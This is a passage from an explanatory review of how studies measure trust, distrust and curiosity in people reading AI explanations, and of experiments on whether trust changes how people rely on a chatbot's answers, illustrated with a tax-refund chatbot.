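| E | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Variance | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 10.0 |

The three separate variances add up to 4.0, so:

alpha = 3/2 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.90

If the answers to the three statements were unrelated, the total would have a variance of 4.0 and alpha would be 0. Here the totals vary much more, because readers who rate one statement highly tend to rate the others highly too.

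The calculation uses only the ratings, not the content of the statements. If the same readers had given the same ratings to "The reply is clear", "The reply is easy to follow" and "The reply is well written", alpha would still be 0.90, but the scale would measure perceived interpretability rather than trust.

Published scales can have this problem too. The closeness subscale of the Trust-In-LLMs Index has an alpha of 0.893. Its three statements are about spending time on prompts, feeling dismay if access to the model were cut off, and expecting a caring response to worries about wellbeing. People who use chatbots a lot may well agree with all three, but someone could also spend an hour rewriting prompts because the model keeps getting things wrong. The reliance subscale includes "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". The end of this statement reverses the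 meaning of its opening words, but De Duro and colleagues suspect that people responded only to the opening. The subscale still has an alpha of 0.781.

Alpha also rises with the number of statements. The 18 word pairs for cognitive trust in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* have an alpha of 0.98. If the pairs vary about equally, their average correlation is about 0.73, and three pairs with the same correlation would have an alpha of only 0.89. The Short Trust in Automation Scale has an alpha of 0.97 with three statements, which implies an average correlation of about 0.91, so people are answering almost the same question three times.

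A high alpha also doesn't show that a scale measures a single thing. For example, the seven trust statements in the Jian checklist might all correlate at 0.7 with each other, and so might the five distrust statements, with no correlation between the two groups. If every statement has a variance of 1, the variances add up to 12 and the total score has a variance of 55.4. Alpha is then 12/11 × (1 − 12/55.4), or about 0.85, which most researchers would call good.

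### Evidence that a scale measures trust

Showing that a scale is valid requires evidence from outside the scale. Hoffman and colleagues describe several kinds of validity and test their scale for satisfaction with explanations against them. Face validity means that the statements plainly refer to the concept, and construct validity means that they fit a theory of it and cover its different aspects. The researchers asked 35 practitioners whether each statement was essential, then had eight volunteers rate good explanations and deliberately bad ones. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that, with so few raters, fell just short of statistical significance.

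Scharowski and colleagues tested the Jian checklist on a far larger sample of 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and the system failed in one of the two. The failing chatbot told its user that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Its average trust score was 2.00, compared with 4.57 for a chatbot that answered correctly, and its distrust score was 4.81, compared with 2.31. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* found similarly large differences with written descriptions of good and bad systems.

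So the checklist responds to how well a system works, but a chatbot that gets the colour of the sky wrong is an easy case. Two versions of a refund explanation would differ much less, and the checklist might miss the difference. A questionnaire about accuracy would also have passed this test, so the result doesn't show that the checklist measures trust in particular. To show that, researchers need cases where trust and perceived quality differ, such as a clear and correct explanation from a company that people suspect of hiding something.

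Researchers also disagree about when two subscales are distinct enough to keep separate. *The persuasive power of large language models* treated benevolence and integrity as one subscale because they correlated at 0.966 after accounting for measurement error. De Duro and colleagues kept closeness and reliance separate despite a correlation of 0.94, partly because psychologists have long distinguished emotional from cognitive trust. If participants barely distinguish between two subscales, a study of explanations gains little by reporting both.

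### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and colleagues thought trust and distrust were opposites. They found correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 between the two, where −1 would be a perfect opposition. Many researchers have therefore reversed the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averaged all 12 ratings into one score. However, the correlations came from people's ratings of words, and someone might still describe the same machine as both "deceptive" and "dependable" even though the words have opposite meanings.

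When people rated actual systems, Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70. Even this probably overstates how strongly the two scores oppose each other, because it pools people who saw a system work with people who saw one fail, and failure pushes the scores in opposite directions. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the correlation at about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

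Positive feelings also correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17). If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the second correlation would have been about −0.41. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, cites research on online banking and shopping in which trust and distrust coexisted.

The main objection is that the split may come from the wording. People sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, and this alone can make those statements form a separate group, as has happened with questionnaires about usability and the look of websites. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this could have happened here, but argue that there are independent theoretical grounds for separating trust from distrust. Their statistical evidence is also not decisive. Treating trust and distrust as separate lowered one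 standard measure of misfit from 0.157 to 0.103, when they wanted a value below 0.06. Two other measures did reach their targets.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found that the statements fell into two groups, but kept the single score, arguing that an alpha of 0.94 suggests that all 12 statements measure something similar. The alpha is weak support for a single score, as the imaginary checklist with an alpha of 0.85 shows.

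The theoretical argument also has a weakness. Scharowski and colleagues describe a person who happily lets a chatbot write poems but always checks the scientific references it gives. They count this as high trust together with high distrust. But it could just as well be high trust for one task and low trust for another, which a single dimension can capture if the question names the task. Someone who both trusts and distrusts a chatbot on the same task would be better evidence. Researchers could also add negatively worded statements about trust, such as "The system is not dependable", and check whether people's answers group by meaning or by wording.

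In the meantime, separate scores for trust and distrust are safer, because a single score can hide large differences. Suppose a newcomer with no opinion of the chatbot gives every statement a 2. After the five distrust statements are reversed, the average is (7 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 12 = 3.7. A regular user who has seen the chatbot do very well and fail badly gives every statement a 6, and averages 4.3. Both appear to have moderate trust. Researchers who keep the two scores can still combine them later if the one-dimensional view turns out to be right.

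### Single questions and behaviour

Many studies ask only one question, such as "How much do you trust this system?" This is quick and hardly interrupts the task, but researchers can't calculate alpha from one answer, and a slip or an unusual reading of the question directly affects the score. *Can we assess attitudes toward AI with single items* compared single questions about positive and negative attitudes to AI with two full questionnaires, in German-speaking samples of 151 and 386 people, and found moderate to large correlations. This gives some support for using single questions as a rough measure, although an attitude to AI is broader than trust in one chatbot.

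Even very short scales can mix trust with other concepts. *Measures for explainable AI* describes a two-question scale that asks whether people trust a machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. The second question is about intended reliance, so someone who trusts the chatbot but can't follow its advice would get a middling score.

Other researchers infer trust from what people do instead of asking them about it. They may count how often a participant's final answer matches the model's, or ask for an answer before and after showing the model's and count how often people who disagreed with the model switch to its answer. Scharowski and colleagues object that studies which record only such behaviour measure reliance and "do not genuinely measure trust".

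The objection is strongest against agreement as a measure. A tax adviser who never looks at the chatbot's answer will still agree with it whenever both of them are right. Counting how often people switch to the model's answer avoids this problem, because they must first have disagreed with it, but it doesn't show why they switched. They may not trust the model at all, like the neighbour who uploaded his document just in case.

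Explanations also make trust harder to measure. A reader may switch to the model's answer because she checked its reasons against the tax rules and they held up. She would have done the same if the reasons had come from a stranger, so counting her switch as trust in the model would be a mistake.

Measures of behaviour don't depend on how people interpret a statement or on a habit of agreeing with everything, and people's behaviour is what ultimately costs the taxpayer money. These are good reasons to record reliance and to call it reliance rather than trust, particularly as trust scores and behaviour can diverge.

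### Choosing a measure

A researcher who wants to compare two refund explanations and control for existing differences between readers should measure propensity to trust, using either the six statements about machines or Körber's three. Both sets are broad, so a participant may be thinking of lifts and cash machines. Changing "machines" to "chatbots" would make the statements fit the study better, but Scharowski and colleagues warn that the scale needs to be checked again after any change in wording. The Trust-In-LLMs Index is already about language models and might suit a sample made up entirely of regular users.

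A study of whether explanations make people trust a chatbot more has to measure trust in that particular chatbot. The Short Trust in Automation Scale is enough in most cases and is short enough to repeat. The full Jian checklist has nine more statements and scores trust and distrust separately. It is worth the extra length when some of the explanations contain errors, because a bad explanation may arouse suspicion as well as lower confidence. A single question makes sense only when people have to answer after each explanation in a long series.

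When readers also rate the quality of the explanation, the trust statements should not mention explanations, because readers may then rate the text again. Two of the three trust statements in the business-process study did mention them. Hoffman and colleagues' scale suits people who have used a tool long enough to know how predictable it is, and PT-LLM-8 suits surveys of what the public thinks of a model's privacy or fairness. To find out whether people rely on the chatbot when they should, researchers have to give participants both correct and incorrect answers and record what they do.

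## How is curiosity about a reason measured?

The business-process researchers measured curiosity with three statements they wrote themselves. Psychologists use longer questionnaires to measure how curious a person is in general, but these may not measure how much she wants to know about one late refund. Researchers can also ask her about the refund directly or watch what she does to find out more. Some measure need for cognition and treat it as curiosity.

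### Questionnaires about general curiosity

On the psychologist Jordan Litman's Epistemic Curiosity Scale, people rate ten statements about the desire for knowledge on a four-point scale from "almost never" to "almost always". Zedelius, Gross and Schooler (2022) describe its two subscales in *Inquisitive but not discerning*. One measures interest curiosity, the pleasure of exploring something new, with statements such as "I find it fascinating to learn new information". The other measures deprivation curiosity, the discomfort of an unanswered question. People who score high on it say they can spend hours on a problem because they "just can't rest without knowing the answer".

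The taxpayer's curiosity about her refund is mostly deprivation curiosity. It is unpleasant, concerns one thing, and will probably end when she gets an answer. A man who spends his holiday reading about the history of taxation has interest curiosity, and an answer may only make him want to learn more.

The two subscales are related, but not closely. Zedelius and colleagues put the usual correlation between them at 0.40 to 0.50. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Intricacies of Curiosity*, found 0.51 among 723 people in China, most of them students. At 0.5, scores on one subscale account for only a quarter of the variation in the other. A single average of all ten statements can therefore hide large differences between the two, as it can with trust and distrust. Zedelius and colleagues also found that the two kinds of curiosity are associated with different ways of treating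 doubtful information, which is another reason to report them separately.

Some of Litman's statements have little to do with late refunds. Tian and colleagues found that the two-part structure fitted their data poorly until they dropped two statements, one about enjoying abstract concepts and one about lying awake over conceptual problems. Broader questionnaires include topics even less related to refunds. *Five-dimensional curiosity-scale (5DCR)* (Grüning and Lechner, 2022) describes an inventory with 24 statements on six facets (despite its name), including thrill seeking and covert curiosity about other people.

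Shorter questionnaires can be unreliable. In *Curiosity across the adult lifespan*, Whatley, Murayama and colleagues (2025) planned to use a three-statement measure of intellectual curiosity alongside Litman's scale, but left it out of their analysis because the answers were so inconsistent (an alpha of 0.15). Litman's ten statements had an alpha of 0.82 in the same sample.

### Asking about one outcome

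To measure curiosity about a particular AI system, Hoffman and colleagues wrote a Curiosity Checklist, which appears in *Measures for explainable AI*. Whenever a participant asks for an explanation, the researcher asks why, and the participant ticks any of six reasons that apply. She may want to know:

- what the AI just did
- whether she understands the system correctly
- what it will do next
- why it did not make some other decision
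- what it would have done if something had been different
- what she missed, because the AI's actions surprised her

Developers can use the answers to tailor an explanation. If most people tick the fourth reason, for example, the system should compare its decision with the alternative they had in mind. Developers can also learn from the answers whether an explanation is stifling curiosity, or which parts of a system most need explaining. Researchers can count the ticks as a measure of "depth of curiosity" and test whether people who tick more reasons respond differently.

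The count of ticked boxes is the weakest part of the checklist, because it measures how many kinds of thing a person wants to know, not how badly she wants to know them. A taxpayer who is desperate to learn why her refund hasn't come, and cares about nothing else, ticks one box, while someone mildly interested in how chatbots work might tick five. People who never ask for an explanation get no score, however curious they are. XAITK's *Curiosity Checklist*, a toolkit page for researchers, also warns that not all users will show curiosity.

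All six reasons are also about the AI system, so in the refund case a researcher would have to replace "the AI" with "the tax office" and check that people still understood the statements as intended.

A simpler method is to ask people how curious they are about a particular reason. Liquin and Lombrozo (2020) did this in three studies with 867 people, reported in *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity*. They define "explanation-seeking curiosity" as the state that motivates a person to look for an explanation. For the first study, they took 40 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why ice cubes crackle when someone pours liquid on them and why most pencils are yellow. Each of the 195 participants saw eight of the facts these questions asked about and rated how curious they were about the reason for each, from 1 to 7. They also rated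 each fact on 13 possible causes of curiosity, including how surprising it was and how useful the answer would be.

Participants then solved some arithmetic problems as a distraction, chose three of their eight questions, and read the answers. This tested whether the curiosity ratings predicted which questions people would choose. The odds of choosing a question rose by a factor of 1.69 for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) added to its curiosity rating.

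Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If people chose three of the eight questions at random, each question would have a 37.5% chance of being chosen, or odds of 0.6. A question one standard deviation above average in curiosity would have odds of about 0.6 × 1.69 = 1.01, or a chance of about 50%. A question one standard deviation below average would have a chance of about 26%. So the ratings predict what people choose to read, though far from perfectly.

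Everyone chose exactly three answers, so people who are curious about everything could not choose more than others. The link between ratings and choices must therefore come from differences between the questions, which a measure of curiosity about one reason should detect.

Curiosity was highest when people expected to learn something. The three strongest predictors were whether participants expected the answer to teach them something new, whether they thought even someone who already knew the answer could learn from it, and whether they expected it to be useful in future. Surprise and not knowing the answer also predicted curiosity, but less strongly. Ratings that compared the fact with what people already knew or believed, including surprise and novelty, explained 21% of the variation in curiosity. Adding expectations about the answer raised this to 51%, but raised the variation explained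 in which answers people chose to read only from 5% to 9%.

Every question on the forum had already interested somebody, so in their second study Liquin and Lombrozo added questions that nobody would normally ask, such as why dogs are a type of canine. They found much the same pattern. The direction of causation is harder to establish. Expecting to learn something may make people curious, but people who are already curious may also expect to learn more from the answer.

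This method suits the refund case. A researcher can tell people that a refund has not arrived after two months and ask how curious they are about why, without mentioning AI. The question takes a few seconds to answer. Someone who is surprised by the delay can still report that she is not curious about it, perhaps because she expects a standard letter that would teach her nothing.

### Why one score per person is not enough

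People are selective about what they want explained. Lombrozo and Liquin (2023), in *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, give the example of someone who wonders why a piecrust is soggy but not why the clock reads 1:37. A questionnaire about general curiosity gives this person one overall score, which doesn't show that they are more curious about the piecrust than the clock.

Suppose three people answer Litman's questionnaire and then rate, from 1 to 7, how much they want to know the reason for three things (the numbers are invented):

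| Person | General curiosity (1–4) | Refund is late | Refund is $100 short | Tax form has a new question | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 3.5 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Taxpayer | 3.0 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| First-time filer | 2.5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The accountant is the most curious in general, but she already knows about this year's backlog, so the late refund doesn't interest her. The first-time filer doesn't know that the refund is late or that the question on the form is new, but he does notice when $100 is missing.

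Each extra half-point on the questionnaire goes with exactly one more point of average curiosity here, but the questionnaire predicts individual ratings poorly. The squared distances of the nine ratings from the overall average of 4 add up to 52. If each rating is replaced by that person's average, they add up to only 6, so general curiosity accounts for 6/52, or about 12%, of the variation. A researcher who studied only the late refund and used the questionnaire as a covariate would treat the accountant as the most curious reader, when the taxpayer is by far the most curious about that refund.

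Real questionnaires predict people's averages less well than this. Whatley and colleagues had 1,218 American adults complete Litman's scale and rate their curiosity about the answers to 63 trivia questions, such as what turns white sugar into brown sugar. The differences between people's average ratings were very consistent, with a reliability of 0.988. But those averages had a correlation of only 0.23 with the questionnaire, so general curiosity accounted for about 5% of the variation. Correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation only to about 0.26.

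Older people scored lower on the questionnaire (a correlation of −0.18) but rated themselves more curious about the trivia (0.16). Whatley and colleagues suggest that older people know more, and so connect a new question to more of what they already know. Trivia questions ask for facts, not reasons, so the pattern may differ for explanations. But if older taxpayers are more curious about why a refund is late, a researcher who measured only general curiosity could conclude that they are less curious.

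In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) described kitchen scenes with a household robot to 33 students and academics. In one scene, a user asks the robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table but first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like the robot to explain itself.

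Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The probability rises by a smaller factor. If half of people want an explanation at one level of surprise, the model predicts that about 77% will want one at the next level. The paper's description of people as more than three times as likely to want an explanation is therefore true only of the odds.

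This fits the idea that curiosity depends on the case, but doesn't prove it. Each person gave between three and six responses, but the published model has no term for the person. It therefore treats the 120 responses as independent and probably understates the uncertainty. Part of the link could also come from people who are surprised by everything and want everything explained. Comparing each person's responses with that person's own average would rule this out. Liquin and Lombrozo's results are stronger evidence on this point, because everyone in their first study had to choose between questions.

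### What people do to find out

People's behaviour can show their curiosity without a questionnaire, but this is hard to observe with chatbots because they usually give reasons without being asked. A researcher could hide the explanation behind a button and record who presses it. A similar test has people choose three of eight questions to have answered, but it shows only which questions they prefer, since someone bored by all eight still has to choose three.

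Asking also depends on knowing what one can ask for. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants rarely asked for sources at first, and received them in 17 of 48 cases. After the researchers showed them examples of useful prompts, they received sources in 30 of 47 cases, an increase that seems unlikely to reflect much greater curiosity.

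In the main experiment, the model's answer came with clickable sources in four of the eight tasks. In these tasks, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked and 45 clicked every time. Overall, participants clicked in about 26% of cases. If everyone had been equally likely to click, about 93 would never have clicked and only one or two would have clicked every time. Clicking is therefore largely a personal habit, at least within a session of about 15 minutes.

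Clicking on a source does not necessarily indicate curiosity. Kim and colleagues use clicks as an indirect measure of reliance, since a person who checks the source is not simply accepting the answer. When participants had clicked, they rated the model's justification lower, at 4.58 out of 7 compared with 5.08 when they had not. They may have clicked because they found the justification weak, or they may have thought less of it after seeing the sources, and neither explanation requires curiosity about the topic.

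Time spent on a task is also hard to interpret as a measure of curiosity. Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a task when they clicked a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't, but the difference may just reflect the time it takes to read a web page. When a correct answer had no sources, adding a paragraph-long explanation increased the average time by only about two seconds. Some people may have skimmed the explanation, while others may have read it carefully and then needed less time to decide. A long pause can also mean that the person is confused or has been interrupted.

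Follow-up questions look more promising because they are in the person's own words, but counting them doesn't show whether the explanation satisfied the person. If the taxpayer replies "What is an income statement?", the explanation has failed to satisfy her. If she replies "Why didn't anyone tell me in March?", it may have satisfied her completely and made her curious about something new.

Kim and colleagues cite research in which children were less likely to repeat a question when the first answer satisfied them, and other research in which satisfaction made people more curious about related matters. In their experiment, participants either wrote a follow-up question or chose a statement that they were satisfied and would not ask one. Participants who were satisfied but had a new question therefore looked the same as dissatisfied ones, and anyone who was dissatisfied but didn't feel like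 typing had to say they were satisfied.

When the model gave a correct answer without sources, 71.4% of participants wrote a question if there was no explanation, compared with 28.2% if there was one. This large drop suggests that most of the questions came from people who found the bare answer inadequate, since an explanation should have led more people to ask out of new interest. The 28.2% are harder to interpret, and could include both people who found the answer inadequate and people with a new interest.

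Users' messages give only limited evidence of whether they are dissatisfied. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested whether computer models could detect dissatisfaction from what users wrote, using conversations in which users had reported how they felt. In English, 17.8% of the labels indicated dissatisfaction, so random guessing would score about 17.8% on the researchers' measure of accuracy, and perfect detection would score 100%. The models scored at most about 33%, 15 percentage points above guessing. They may do better if they can compare a message with the user's previous one, since a sudden change in how someone writes can signal dissatisfaction.

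In a controlled study, researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by asking participants two separate questions after the explanation: whether it answered what they wanted to know, and whether they now want to know anything else.

### Need for cognition as a substitute

Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, overlaps with curiosity. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the need for cognition scale and Litman's curiosity scale. Correcting for measurement error in both would raise this to about 0.69, but each scale would still leave about half of the variation in the other unexplained.

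The difference can affect what people want from an explanation. If the taxpayer hates puzzles but badly wants to know where her money is, a good explanation saves her the thinking. A person who loves puzzles might prefer to work out the reason from the tax rules, and be a little disappointed if the chatbot explains it first.

Need for cognition is also only weakly related to some kinds of curiosity. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between it and curiosity about other people. This could matter when a reader wants to know why a tax officer rejected a claim, because the reader may be as curious about the officer as about the rules. And since the scale gives each person a single score, it can't show that the accountant is curious about the new question on the form but not about the late refund.

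The scale still helps predict who will work through a long or difficult explanation, because that depends on a willingness to think hard as well as a wish to know. To measure curiosity about the refund, researchers should ask readers whether they were curious about it.

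## Do people who trust the model more rely more on its explanations?

People who report more trust in a model are somewhat more likely to adopt its answers. It is much less certain whether trust also changes how explanations affect this likelihood. In the business-process and tax studies, participants with more trust rated explanations higher, but no one had to act on the explanations. The evidence on reliance comes from experiments in which people accepted or rejected a model's answers.

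Trust could make taxpayers more likely to act on the refund chatbot's answers without changing the effect of its explanations. Trust could also be a moderator, meaning that it changes that effect. Explanations might persuade only taxpayers who already trust the chatbot, or only wary ones, since trusting taxpayers may act on an answer without an explanation. Researchers can't tell these cases apart if every participant sees an explanation.

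### What explanations do on average

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Its replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. The last column below averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

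| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

An explanation raised agreement with Theta's answers by about 9 percentage points when they were right and about 7 when they were wrong, averaged over replies with and without sources. In replies without an explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points but lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. All the links were real and most led to accurate pages, so the effect of sources may not hold for a chatbot that invents them.

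People who saw only an answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Many participants would have picked the wrong answer without Theta, so their agreement with Theta wasn't reliance on it. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

The best kind of reply also depends on how often the model is right. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had reacted to each reply in the same way, their accuracy would have been about 63% with the answer only, 69% with sources, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. An explanation that increases overreliance can still leave people better off if the model is usually right. (People might also treat a better model differently, which this calculation ignores.)

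Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not add contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred in the explanations for three questions, and people may have doubted those answers anyway.

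Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested other kinds of explanation on harder material. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most could follow but not solve. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers, while the others also saw one of the following:

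- an argument for the answer
- arguments for and against it
- the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before it answers
- a summary of that trace

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
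| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

People who saw the full reasoning trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they distinguished the two as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call "false trust", was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups.

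Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points. The rise in accepted wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0% could easily be due to chance, and so could the fall to 46.9%. This study is too small to show that arguments on both sides work better than the alternatives, but they are worth testing in a larger one.

An explanation can make people follow an algorithm's mistake even when the explanation reveals it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with help from an algorithm, which was not a language model. Three of its ratings were far too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of what had counted for and against each applicant. For a bad rating, the chart might show an excellent final grade as a serious weakness. The researchers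 hoped that people would compare the chart with the CV and notice the error. Instead, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the bad ratings than people who didn't. When the ratings were accurate, the charts made little difference.

These experiments show how explanations affect people on average. An average rise of 7 points in overreliance could mean that everyone became slightly less careful, or that a trusting minority stopped checking altogether. Kim and colleagues can't say which, because they didn't measure what participants thought of Theta in general.

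### Trust from one answer to the next

To find out, researchers need to measure how much people trust the model before they decide. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each participant 30 problems. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI assistant's advice and how confident it was, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The researchers used each rating to predict what the participant did on the next problem.

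The researchers looked only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the assistant's, because people who already agreed with it may not have relied on it. People switched to the assistant's answer more often when they had just reported high trust. Doctors overrelied on the assistant more often when their trust was high, accepting 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. They underrelied on it more often when their trust was low, rejecting 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

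The researchers grouped decisions by trust level, then correlated the trust level with the percentage of switches in each group. This gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. Grouping averages out other factors that affect a decision, so these correlations can be much higher than the correlation between trust and switching across individual decisions.

For example, suppose people switch 20% of the time at trust level 0, 25% at level 1, and so on up to 70% at level 10, with equal numbers of decisions at each level. Across the 11 groups, the correlation between trust level and switching rate is 1. Across individual decisions, the correlation between trust and switching is only about 0.32, because even at level 10 people decline to switch 30% of the time. Reliance can therefore rise very regularly with trust, while trust still predicts poorly whether the taxpayer will send her March statement tonight.

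People rated their trust before the next decision, so that decision can't have influenced the rating, as it could in studies that ask about trust at the end. But trust wasn't randomly assigned. A doctor who finds the cases difficult may trust the assistant more and switch to its diagnosis more often because she doubts her own. Learning that she was wrong and the assistant was right could also raise her trust and lower her self-confidence at the same time.

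### Fitting the explanation to the reader's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason then ran experiments in which the assistant's behaviour depended on the latest trust rating. When trust was 4 or lower, it added a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was 9 or 10, it added a counter-explanation giving reasons the answer might be wrong. Other participants saw an explanation every time or never. The researchers randomly assigned people to these conditions, with 30 people in each condition for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

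They measured "total inappropriate reliance" as the share of right advice that people rejected plus the share of wrong advice that they accepted. If people reject 40% of right advice and accept 30% of wrong advice, the total is 70%. Compared with no explanation, supporting explanations shown when trust was low reduced this total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and on how accurate the assistant's confidence estimates were. Counter-explanations shown when trust was high reduced it by 19% to 36%. Both kinds of explanation also made people's final answers more accurate.

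Adapting explanations also worked with a real language model, Meta's small Llama 3.1, on the science questions. When trust was low, people rejected 44.4% of the model's right answers when it adapted its explanations and 65.1% when it didn't. When trust was high, they accepted 42.4% of its wrong answers when it adapted its explanations and 56.4% when it didn't.

So a chatbot can give more useful explanations if it adapts them to how much a person trusts it. This doesn't show that the same explanation affects trusting and wary readers differently, because the two groups got different explanations. Better evidence comes from the people who saw a supporting explanation every time. In two of the three settings, these constant explanations reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was low but not overall, which suggests that they increased it when trust was higher. In the third setting, they made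 people with low trust reject even more right answers. The researchers suspect that these people had stopped believing the explanations after seeing too many misleading ones.

The pattern in the first two settings is roughly the reverse of the business-process researchers' proposal that better explanations mainly benefit readers who trust the model. Both could be true, since one is about how good an explanation seems and the other is about what people do after reading it. A reader who trusts the model might admire a detailed explanation even though they would have followed the advice without it.

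The comparisons at low trust have a weakness. The researchers randomly assigned people to conditions, but not to levels of trust. Someone whose trust recovers after a helpful explanation no longer counts as a low-trust reader, while a similar person who saw no explanation still does. The low-trust groups can therefore contain different kinds of people. Giving supporting explanations when trust was low also improved the results across all disagreements, whatever the person's trust. This is reassuring, but the researchers did not test those differences for significance.

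Time to think may have helped as well. Anyone who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause without an explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high. At low trust, a message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help, but it appeared before the advice and so gave people no extra time to consider it. A fairer test would make everyone wait equally long, with or without an explanation.

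A tax authority would also have to find out how much each person trusts its chatbot. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from what happened during the session, such as how often the assistant had recently been right. Their best estimate correlated with people's own ratings at about 0.51. None of their methods was good at spotting moments of very high or low trust, so for now the chatbot would probably have to ask people how much they trust it.

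### Changing trust through the adviser's record

If trust affects reliance, then changing trust should change reliance. Researchers can change trust indirectly, by giving an adviser a good or bad record and letting people learn from it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it was always right, always wrong or right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the adviser's answer.

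In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the last discussion, the adviser persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 other students had the same discussions but never learned the correct answers. The adviser persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of the corresponding groups, so its record made no difference.

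The last discussion in these experiments was about a question on which people had little confidence. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because the last discussion was about the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly chose which participants would learn the correct answers, and replaced half the discussions with a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

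| Type of advice | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Hint, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Discussion, correct answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, correct answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

Every percentage in this table measures overreliance, because everyone who changed their answer switched from a right one to a wrong one. Among people who could see that the adviser had been right four times, two thirds gave up their correct answer. That record gave them good reason to trust the adviser, but it also made the adviser's first mistake more likely to mislead them.

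When people didn't learn the correct answers, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more of them (48% compared with 38%). This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.351), so it isn't evidence that bad advisers are more convincing. The result does suggest that people can't learn whom to trust if nobody tells them who was right. The taxpayer is in a better position than most chatbot users because she eventually finds out whether she gets her refund, while someone who asks a chatbot why a marriage failed may never find out whether the answer was right.

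Because the hints contained no reasons, the table can also be used to check whether trust changes how much reasons add. Among people who knew that the adviser had always been right, a discussion persuaded 42 percentage points more than a hint did (67% against 25%). Among those who knew that it had always been wrong, a discussion added only 15 points (21% against 6%). By this measure, reasons are much more persuasive when they come from a trusted adviser.

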